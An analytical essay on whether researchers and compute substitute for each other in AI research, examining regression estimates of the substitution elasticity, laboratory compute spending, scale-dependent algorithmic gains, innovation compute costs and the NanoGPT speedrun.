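The rise in compute's share of AI laboratories' spending has two interpretations, depending on whether the input is measured as compute or as near-frontier experiments. Compute became much cheaper relative to pay, and laboratories increased compute per employee by enough to raise compute's share of spending. Firms do this when one input is a good substitute for the other. But frontier training runs grew faster than the price of compute fell, so a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to pay. Laboratories kept paying for these experiments even as the experiments' share of spending rose, as firms do when they can't easily do without an input that is getting more expensive.

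Which of the two versions is right depends on how large an experiment must be to be informative, and the regressions can't settle that. Whitfill and Wu said they would favour the near-frontier version if they had to choose. They reasoned that if total compute were the right input, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't change the estimate of σ, but the estimate changes enormously. They acknowledged that this argument is far from conclusive, and the way they constructed their data weakens it further.

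### Training compute on both sides of the equation

Because Whitfill and Wu set K to one third of T, the outcome they were trying to explain is

ln(K/H) = ln T − ln 3 − ln H

The second regression therefore has ln T on both sides. Subtracting it from both leaves headcount as the only outcome:

−ln H = σ · ln(w/r) + b · ln T + constant

where b is whatever coefficient fits best. The estimate of −0.10 means only that, for a given amount of training compute, headcount was no lower when researchers were more expensive relative to compute. It can't reveal how laboratories trade researchers against experiments, because the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in the data. For any given x, every laboratory has exactly x/3 of them every year. It is also no surprise that adding training compute changes the estimate so much, since the outcome was built from it.

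Whitfill and Wu recognised that the near-frontier estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio of research to training compute had changed. We can see how much this matters by calculating σ from growth rates. Suppose training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, staff grow 2.5-fold, pay stays constant and the price of compute halves every two years. Suppose also that research compute is a constant fraction of training compute, and that relative prices explain the whole change in compute or experiments per employee. Compute per employee then grows 1.8-fold a year while its price falls 1.41-fold, so σ is ln 1.8 / ln 1.41, or about 1.7. Near-frontier experiments per employee fall 2.5-fold a year while the price of each rises 3.2-fold, so σ is about 0.8.

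| Research compute relative to training compute | σ with compute as the input | σ with near-frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| Falls 30% a year | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Stays constant | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Rises 50% a year | 2.9 | 0.4 |

These figures are illustrative, but both conclusions reverse between the first row and the second. The middle row also shows that the near-frontier version need not give a σ close to zero, even with a constant ratio. Whitfill and Wu's model implies that b should equal −σ. The growth-rate calculation imposes this condition, but their regression does not constrain b.

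### How OpenAI divided its compute

The one-third ratio is doubtful even for the company and year it comes from. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, including about $500 million on the final training runs of released models. The remaining 90% went on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work. Epoch AI based this split on press reports of OpenAI's total compute spending and its own estimates of the training cost of each model OpenAI released between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios for Chinese companies and for the OLMo 3 model family.

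Epoch AI estimates that research compute was nine times final training compute, rather than a third of it. This 27-fold difference probably arises because the two sources define training differently. A critic pointed out that the $3 billion OpenAI reportedly spent on training in 2024 would have paid for about 50 models the size of GPT-4, so a large part of this "training" was probably experimental.

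The same critic found that Whitfill and Wu's method puts OpenAI's research compute at about $30 million, compared with reported spending of at least $1 billion. Whitfill and Wu replied that such an error doesn't bias σ if it is unrelated to relative prices. For example, if true research compute is always 27 times their figure, only the regression's constant changes. This is correct, but they accepted that such a large discrepancy should make people less confident in the estimates.

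It is a bigger problem if the ratio of research to training compute changes over time, and OpenAI's seems to have changed soon after the sample ends. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, the company's R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even though its new flagship model needed a smaller final training run than the previous one. If OpenAI spent no more on final runs in 2025 than in 2024, its ratio roughly doubled, from 9 to 17. Nobody has published comparable figures for 2014 to 2023, when most of the 27 observations fall.

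### Cheaper experiments and other objections

Another objection is that better algorithms also make experiments cheaper, so the effective price of experimental compute has fallen faster than the rental price used in the first regression. Whitfill and Wu accepted this and recalculated the price, assuming that algorithmic efficiency doubled every eight months. This gave a σ of 0.89. They describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check, but this estimate is below 1, while the first was above it.

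The adjustment itself seems to be incomplete. If better algorithms make each unit of compute go further, laboratories have more effective compute as well as cheaper effective compute, and A belongs on both sides of the equation:

ln(A·K/H) = σ · ln(A·w/r) + constant

Whitfill and Wu appear to have added A only to the price. A rough correction that treats every series as a smooth trend gives a σ of about 1.5, which is lower than the original 2.58 but still above 1. In the near-frontier version, A cancels out if algorithms improve experiments and final training runs equally.

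Critics also question whether laboratories choose the cheapest combination of inputs. One guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its output 1.5-fold, while doubling its chips would raise it 1.18-fold. If so, an extra 1% of researchers adds about 2.5 times as much output as an extra 1% of compute, and at σ = 1 Anthropic should spend about 2.5 times as much on researchers as on compute. The critic thought it spent only about 0.28 times as much, a ninefold mismatch. Whitfill and Wu replied with OpenAI's figures, which imply that it spends 0.7 times as much on researchers as on compute, but this is still a mismatch of about 3.5-fold.

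The guess about Anthropic may be wrong, but laboratories have good reasons to stop hiring before the value a new researcher adds falls to the level of their pay. New staff need managers and training, and a company that triples in size every year may not be able to absorb more people at any salary. Whitfill and Wu agreed that changes over time in the cost of rapid hiring or in bulk discounts on chips could bias their estimate of σ. They suggested using each laboratory's earlier headcount to allow for this.

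Share-based pay probably biases the first estimate upwards. Whitfill and Wu measured salaries and assumed they were a constant 40% of total pay. But a share in a leading laboratory is now worth hundreds of times what it was in 2017, so total pay has probably risen faster than salaries. If so, the relative price of researchers rose by more than they estimated, each 1% of that rise led to a smaller increase in compute per employee, and σ is lower than 2.58.

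σ may also have changed as laboratories grew. Whitfill and Wu noted that if it falls over time, AI-driven progress could accelerate for a while and then fizzle out once σ drops below 1. A regression that fits one σ to the whole decade would miss this.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now describe the findings as inconclusive. The first estimate is the better of the two because it uses data on how compute per employee changed. But a σ of 2.58 mainly reflects laboratories training much larger models as chips got cheaper, which they would have wanted to do even if compute were useless for research.

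### Randomised budgets and surveys of managers

The most direct way to measure σ would be to change one input and see what happens. Cunningham and colleagues propose that laboratories give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute. Random assignment would remove most of the problems with spending data, because a team's budget would no longer depend on share prices, contracts or management's expectations. It would be expensive, though, so they suggest two cheaper substitutes. A laboratory could vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, or it could ask managers how much more progress they would make with:

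- twice the researchers and the same compute
- twice the compute and the same researchers
- twice as much of both.

The three answers are enough to show whether σ is above or below 1. If the gain from doubling both researchers and compute is larger than the product of the gains from doubling each alone, the inputs are complements and σ is below 1. If it is smaller, they are substitutes and σ is above 1. If the two are equal, σ is 1. This test works whatever the weights of the inputs and the returns to research effort.

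Doubling is a weak test, however. With equal weights and λ = 1, doubling one input multiplies research effort by 1.33 if σ is 0.5 and by 1.46 if σ is 2. A manager whose estimate changed from a 35% gain to a 45% gain would move the implied σ from about 0.6 to 1.7, and few managers can predict research progress that precisely. Larger changes separate the cases much better:

| Change | Effort at σ = 0.5 | Effort at σ = 1 | Effort at σ = 2 |
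|---|---|---|---|
| Double one input | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| Multiply one input by ten | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Cut one input to a tenth | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.43 |

Few laboratories could give a team ten times its usual compute, but many could cut a team's compute to a tenth. With equal weights, the two changes are equally informative, since the outcomes at σ = 2 and σ = 0.5 differ by a factor of about 2.4 in both cases. Which input the laboratory cuts matters more. Cutting only compute to a tenth approximates a laboratory where AI systems have made researchers plentiful, while cutting only staff to a tenth approximates one that can buy chips but can't hire.

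Even a well-run trial would have weaknesses. Teams share ideas, so one with little compute could benefit from another's experiments. A team might also need months to adapt to an unfamiliar budget, in which case a short trial would underestimate σ. Using AI labour makes the trial cheaper but less like human research. In METR's attempt at the NanoGPT speedrun, for instance, the agents seemed to waste experiments, so they might gain more from extra compute than good researchers would.

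*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* makes a broader case for such trials. Existing estimates of the returns to research rely on input measures that miss a lot. Counts of papers leave out ideas from other fields, and measures of a laboratory's own staff and compute leave out the outside research it draws on. An experiment controls the inputs directly, whereas more historical data of the same kind would have the same gaps. Because compute and staff have mostly grown together, an experiment would also help separate their effects.

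No laboratory appears to have published a trial of this kind. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed surveys and field experiments inside frontier laboratories as future work. They also found no public data on the share of research spending that goes on running AI systems. Whitfill and Wu's regression assumes that AI systems do no research labour, which is no longer reasonable, so nobody can extend it past 2024 without that data.

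### DeepSeek under export controls

American restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China may provide a natural experiment, because they reduce the compute available to Chinese laboratories without reducing the number of Chinese researchers. If compute and researchers were poor substitutes, those laboratories should have fallen steadily behind. Yet DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 model within months while using less training compute, which Epoch AI presents as a puzzle.

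The simplest explanation is that DeepSeek used methods that others had already found. Once a laboratory has shown that a method works, its competitors can skip most of the failed experiments. If 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute goes on work other than final training runs, a competitor that avoided all of this work would need only a tenth of the compute, whatever the value of σ. DeepSeek's success is good evidence that ideas spread quickly between laboratories, but weak evidence that talented researchers can do without experiments, because OpenAI may already have run many of the experiments DeepSeek needed.

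The size of the compute shortage is also unclear. Trade data in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* are consistent with smugglers having moved more than $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia in 2024 and 2025. But Chinese developers still seem to have much less compute than their American rivals. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Huawei's data centre at Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. The comparison with o1 covers only training compute, so it doesn't show how much compute DeepSeek used for experiments.

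A more useful test would exclude imitation by counting only methods that Chinese laboratories discovered first. If these laboratories discovered fewer methods after the controls took effect, relative to laboratories elsewhere with similar staff, that would suggest compute is hard to replace. Even then, a laboratory short of chips may work harder on methods that save compute, so it could produce more of the ideas that count as algorithmic progress and fewer of other kinds.

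Comparing research budgets between countries might also help show whether σ is above 1. Export controls make compute more expensive in China, and Chinese researchers probably earn less than American ones. If σ is above 1, Chinese laboratories should therefore spend a smaller share of their research budgets on compute than American laboratories do. But the Chinese company Z.ai devoted 58% of its total spending to R&D compute in the first half of 2025, the highest share among the three companies that Epoch AI compared. This hints that compute and researchers are complements, but the figure is a share of all spending, and it may be high because Z.ai had fewer customers to serve.

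Deliveries of new data centres could provide a cleaner natural experiment than export controls. A laboratory orders capacity a year or more ahead, so construction delays can change how much compute it has for reasons unrelated to the quality of its current research, while its headcount hardly changes. Comparing the pace of algorithmic improvement before and after a late delivery would help show what extra compute adds. An outsider would need to know how much of the new capacity went to experiments, and Anthropic, for one, doesn't disclose how it decides that share.

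## How large the experiments behind AI advances must be

The size of a useful experiment determines how many ideas a laboratory can test. Suppose a laboratory has 10^26 operations a year for experiments. If each test takes 10^19 operations, it can run ten million, far more than its researchers could design or interpret, so people are the scarce input. If each test takes 1% of a frontier training run of 10^25 operations, it can run only 1,000, and if frontier runs grow fourfold while its compute budget stays the same, only 250. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ differ so much because they rest on different assumptions about how large useful experiments must be.

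Researchers need some compute to discover an idea, and a laboratory may need much more to confirm that it works in large models. Even then, the idea may save little compute until training runs reach a certain size. The Transformer, for example, took little compute to discover, but most of its benefit came later, in much larger models.

### Gains that grow with the training run

Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one component at a time with an older equivalent and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most components made little difference. A newer activation function (a formula applied inside each layer) reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, and a newer way of encoding word order reduced it by a factor of 1.44. Newer schedules for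 the learning rate saved less than 5%. The largest reductions, a factor of 1.87 each, came from a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters) and from rescaling signals at a different point in each layer.

Even these figures overstate the combined saving. Multiplying the separate savings from four newer components gives a factor of 3.43, but a Transformer with all four needed only 1.33 times less compute than one with none. Swapping a single component probably does extra damage because the others no longer suit it.

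Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs, older Transformers and modern Transformers at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters. Older and modern Transformers improved with compute at nearly the same rate, so the newer components save a similar proportion of compute at every size tested. LSTMs improved more slowly. The part of the loss that training can remove fell in proportion to C^−0.067 for the LSTM and C^−0.093 for the modern Transformer, where C is training compute.

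That small difference in exponents has a very large effect over many orders of magnitude. Setting the two fitted losses equal shows how much more compute an LSTM needs to match a Transformer trained with C operations:

saving ≈ 9.4 × 10^−6 · C^0.388

| Transformer's training compute (operations) | Compute an LSTM needs for the same loss | Saving from the newer activation function, if constant |
|---|---|---|
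| 10^13 | about the same | 1.17× |
| 10^15 | 6× as much | 1.17× |
| 10^17 | 37× | 1.17× |
| 10^20 | 540× | 1.17× |
| 10^23 | 7,900× | 1.17× |

Only the rows for 10^15 and 10^17 operations are close in scale to the experiments. If the fitted lines also hold at smaller scales, a researcher comparing the two designs at 10^13 operations would have seen no reason to switch.

The other change that matters more at scale is a new rule for dividing a training budget between model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on bigger models. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that developers should increase model size and data in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the compute saved by the newer rule but did not measure it. By their formula, a developer who followed the older rule would use about 7% more compute than necessary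 at 10^18 operations, about 20% more at 10^20, and seven times as much as necessary at 10^23.

Extrapolated to a 2025 frontier of 2 × 10^23 operations, all the changes studied together give a 21,400-fold gain over the LSTM. The two scale-dependent changes, the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule, account for 91% of that gain, measured on a log scale because gains multiply. The Transformer contributes a factor of 846, the Chinchilla rule nearly 10, and everything else about 2.5. The abstract of the version presented at the ICML conference in 2026 gives a share of close to 90% for progress up to 2023.

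The share of progress due to the two scale-dependent changes is more reliable than the total gain. In the paper's sensitivity analysis, the central estimate of the gain by 2023 is 3,360-fold, compared with 6,930-fold in the abstract. Varying the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives estimates from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, but the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the progress.

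Gundlach and colleagues probably understate how much algorithmic progress depends on scale. They credit mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each word, with a constant twofold saving in compute. A commenter on MIT FutureTech's summary argues that the saving is three- to sixfold, because many comparisons give these models too little data. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the saving grows with compute, reaching sevenfold at 10^22 operations in one and twentyfold at 10^20 in the other. However, Gundlach and colleagues did not test better data experimentally, and their measure of progress leaves out post-training. There is no comparable curve showing how the gains from either change with scale, so the 91% describes the training of raw language models, not AI progress in general.

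### What 36 innovations cost to develop

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute researchers used to develop ideas that proved useful. He listed 36 innovations in the training of Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the models they were based on. For each one, he added up the compute for all the experiments reported in the original paper.

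| Innovation | Year | Operations reported in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, which splits text into word fragments | 2015 | 9 × 10^18 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10^19 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to run part of the Transformer | 2022 | 6 × 10^20 |
| Chinchilla rule | 2022 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| Multi-head latent attention, DeepSeek's memory-saving design | 2024 | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 |

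Nine of the 36 took a negligible number of operations. Most of these do the same arithmetic more efficiently, so nobody had to train a whole model to check that the result was as good.

Barnett then asked how many innovations a cap on compute would have blocked. Capping operations at the amount used to train GPT-2 would have blocked about half, and so would restricting researchers to hardware no faster than eight H100 chips. By the figures in his list, a cap of 10^21 operations would have blocked 18 innovations, a cap of 10^22 would have blocked 12, and a cap of 10^23 would have blocked 7. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

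Recent innovations used much more compute than the averages suggest. All eight innovations from 2024 used more than 10^21 operations, and seven of them used more than 6 × 10^22. Among innovations that required a meaningful amount of compute, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). A cap that would have allowed half of the past decade's ideas might therefore block nearly all the new ones that involve training models.

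But the compute used in frontier training runs grew even faster, about 4.2-fold a year according to the Epoch AI estimate that Gundlach and colleagues use. So the compute behind a typical published innovation fell by about 40% a year relative to the frontier. This is evidence against the strict version of the near-frontier view, which holds that useful experiments have to grow as fast as the largest models.

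Barnett's method has several weaknesses, most of which he acknowledges. Papers seldom report failed experiments, so his figures are a lower bound on the compute that researchers used. If failures made up most of the work, as they may at a leading laboratory, the total used could be many times higher. The compute that researchers needed could still be below his figures, because a team with less compute could have run smaller tests or stopped bad ones earlier. He also leaves out the earlier research that each paper built on, post-training, and anything that closed laboratories kept secret.

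His figures also leave out most of the compute needed to confirm that an idea works at scale, because he counts the first paper and not the follow-up work. The catalogue contains one example, fill-in-the-middle training, which teaches a model to fill a gap in a text. The paper that introduced the method in 2022 used 6.6 × 10^22 operations. DeepSeek used even more, 8.6 × 10^22, to validate it two years later.

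Another problem is that the count gives each innovation equal weight. If Gundlach and colleagues are even roughly right, two of the 36 produced most of the measured gain, so the effect of a cap that blocks half of them depends mostly on which half. At 10^21 operations, the cap would have allowed the Transformer paper and blocked the Chinchilla study as DeepMind ran it. Barnett suggests that future work weight innovations by their value.

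### A contest on a very small model

The NanoGPT speedrun shows what researchers can discover with small experiments, because every run trains a model of about 124 million parameters. The record time has kept falling since March 2026, and Wang (2026) reported in June that the AI company Recursive had cut it from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds. Eight H100 chips can perform at most about 6 × 10^17 ordinary operations in that time, less than a fiftieth of the number Barnett counts for the Transformer paper.

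Contestants mostly borrowed ideas at first but have since invented more of their own. METR classed only one of the first 20 records as an original invention, compared with a third of the later ones. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* notes that many of the improvements from the second half of 2025 had not appeared anywhere outside the contest's code.

Muon, an optimiser, was the only invention among the early records, and it is the best evidence that the contest's ideas can transfer to larger models. Two Chinese developers later used it to train the frontier-scale models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Muon also seems to save a similar proportion of compute at every model size, according to research cited by Gundlach and colleagues, so a small test gave a fairly good idea of its value.

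The evidence that the contest's methods as a whole transfer to larger models is encouraging but limited. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* reports that they save nearly as much on a model of 1.5 billion parameters as on one of 124 million. The larger model is about twelve times the size of the smaller one, whereas frontier models can have a thousand times as many parameters as the contest's model. The contest's founder, Keller Jordan, has said that some of the innovations are unlikely to scale. Some may help only at one size, such as a learning rate tuned to the contest's model.

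The post also compares the contest with the scaling experiments' prediction for a model of this size. The contest's pace implies a 6.8-fold gain between 2019 and 2023, while the experiments imply a 2.9-fold one. Tricks that don't scale could explain part of the gap, though the experiments may also have missed some useful innovations.

Small experiments can still use a lot of compute in total, so a laboratory that relies on trial and error may be short of it. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), AI agents spent two weeks on a related contest. Entrants try to reach the target in fewer training steps, and may change little except the optimiser. The agents made about 10,000 runs, using around 14,000 chip-hours, and lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, this 2% improvement took about 2 × 10^22 operations,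 or some 500 times the compute in the Transformer paper.

### Whether compute causes algorithmic progress

Critics are partly right that algorithmic progress is compute in another form, but the strength of their case depends on what the compute is used for.

The case that AI advances require large experiments is weakest for discovery. The Transformer's inventors trained all their models on a machine with eight chips, and in the scaling experiments the Transformer already saved more compute at 10^15 operations than any other single change. The Muon optimizer came from an even smaller experiment. Neither discovery needed a model near the frontier, though more compute would have allowed more attempts.

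Forethought argues that bigger experiments can make some ideas easier to notice. If nobody had invented the Transformer, even a badly built one would be hard to miss at today's scale, because it would still beat an LSTM by a factor of perhaps 100 rather than 1,000. Small experiments can hide ideas such as the Chinchilla rule, which saves only about 7% at 10^18 operations. A researcher could easily mistake a saving that small for the effect of a badly chosen learning rate.

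Better experimental design could also have revealed that rule. Later researchers traced Kaplan and colleagues' error to small models, parameters left out of the count, and a warm-up period that did not vary with the size of the run. A more careful team might have found at least part of the mistake without larger runs. This looks like a case of researchers substituting for compute, although the right experiment is much easier to design once someone has published the answer.

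Confirming that a method works on large models probably needs much more compute, but there is little data on how much. Methods that help small models sometimes do nothing for large ones, or make them worse, so developers test them again at increasing sizes before a big run. One commentator guesses that laboratories usually test new methods within a factor of 100 of the final training compute. For a run of 10^25 operations, that would mean tests of at least 10^23, about the same as Barnett's figures for whole papers in 2024.

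Some methods discovered on small models still work on much larger ones, which suggests that near-frontier tests are not the only informative ones. Developers still use Transformers and mixture-of-experts designs, for example, even though training runs have grown by many orders of magnitude. Many other methods stopped working as models grew, and laboratories seem to have learned which ones would survive only by running large tests. Small experiments therefore seem to produce good candidates, which large experiments then screen for failures at scale.

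The evidence that scale matters is strongest for how much benefit an advance brings. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if a developer trained the same modern design with 4.2 times more compute each year, with no new ideas, its efficiency would appear to rise by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but not at all relative to an ordinary Transformer. Forethought calculates that if training compute had stayed at 10^18 operations, efficiency would have risen 155-fold between 2017 and 2025 instead of 21,400-fold, doubling about every 13 months instead of every seven. Nearly all of that smaller gain would have come from the Transformer.

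This effect comes from training compute rather than experimental compute, so it isn't direct evidence about σ. But a forecaster who fits the idea production function to measured efficiency will credit researchers and their experiments with gains that came from larger training runs. Holding a laboratory's compute fixed would then slow progress more than the fitted function predicts, even if researchers were excellent substitutes for experiments.

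How much progress would slow is uncertain, because two large changes are too few to show how often such changes occur. Some readers of the research conclude that software alone can't produce very rapid progress, because the other innovations contributed so little. Others reply that a third change on the scale of the Transformer could arrive at any time. Forethought adds that today's training runs may already be large enough to reveal ideas that nobody could have noticed in smaller ones. If so, past progress at a fixed scale is a poor guide to the future.

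### Whether researchers wait for compute, tools or ideas

Researchers' accounts suggest that good judgement about ideas is much scarcer than ideas themselves. In a 2024 interview, a researcher at a leading laboratory said that many of his colleagues had long lists of ideas to try, and that the hard part was deciding which to pursue on imperfect information, since a trend that held in small models might fail in larger ones. Much of the work went into understanding why an idea had failed. He also said that laboratories had to keep training big models partly because they learned things from them that they couldn't learn from small ones.

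That account supports both the headcount view and the view that researchers and compute limit each other. With better judgement, researchers would need fewer experiments, but some of the information they need comes only from large runs. One interview isn't enough to establish which shortage delays a laboratory more.

Whether compute or human time limits progress probably depends on how long an experiment takes. A NanoGPT run takes less than two minutes, so a contestant with eight chips rarely waits long for a result. The contributors who estimated 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement were therefore describing a shortage of human time. A researcher whose test occupies thousands of chips for a week can spend far longer waiting for a place on the cluster than thinking of the next change.

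Poor tools can hold up research even when chips and ideas are available. METR describes a bug that made the NanoGPT code ignore one of its settings. Contestants missed it for months, until an AI research system called Station found it. Any experiment that varied that setting in the affected code would have used compute and taught the researcher nothing. Better software would have made both people and chips more productive.

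Access to a large cluster can also matter more than the total compute a team uses. Barnett lists a 2021 method for splitting a model across many chips that took a negligible number of operations to develop but needed hardware as fast as about 480 H100s. A small team could have enough total compute for such a test but no cluster fast enough to run it. Adding up a laboratory's experimental compute over a year would miss this kind of shortage, as would asking its researchers only whether they had enough chips.
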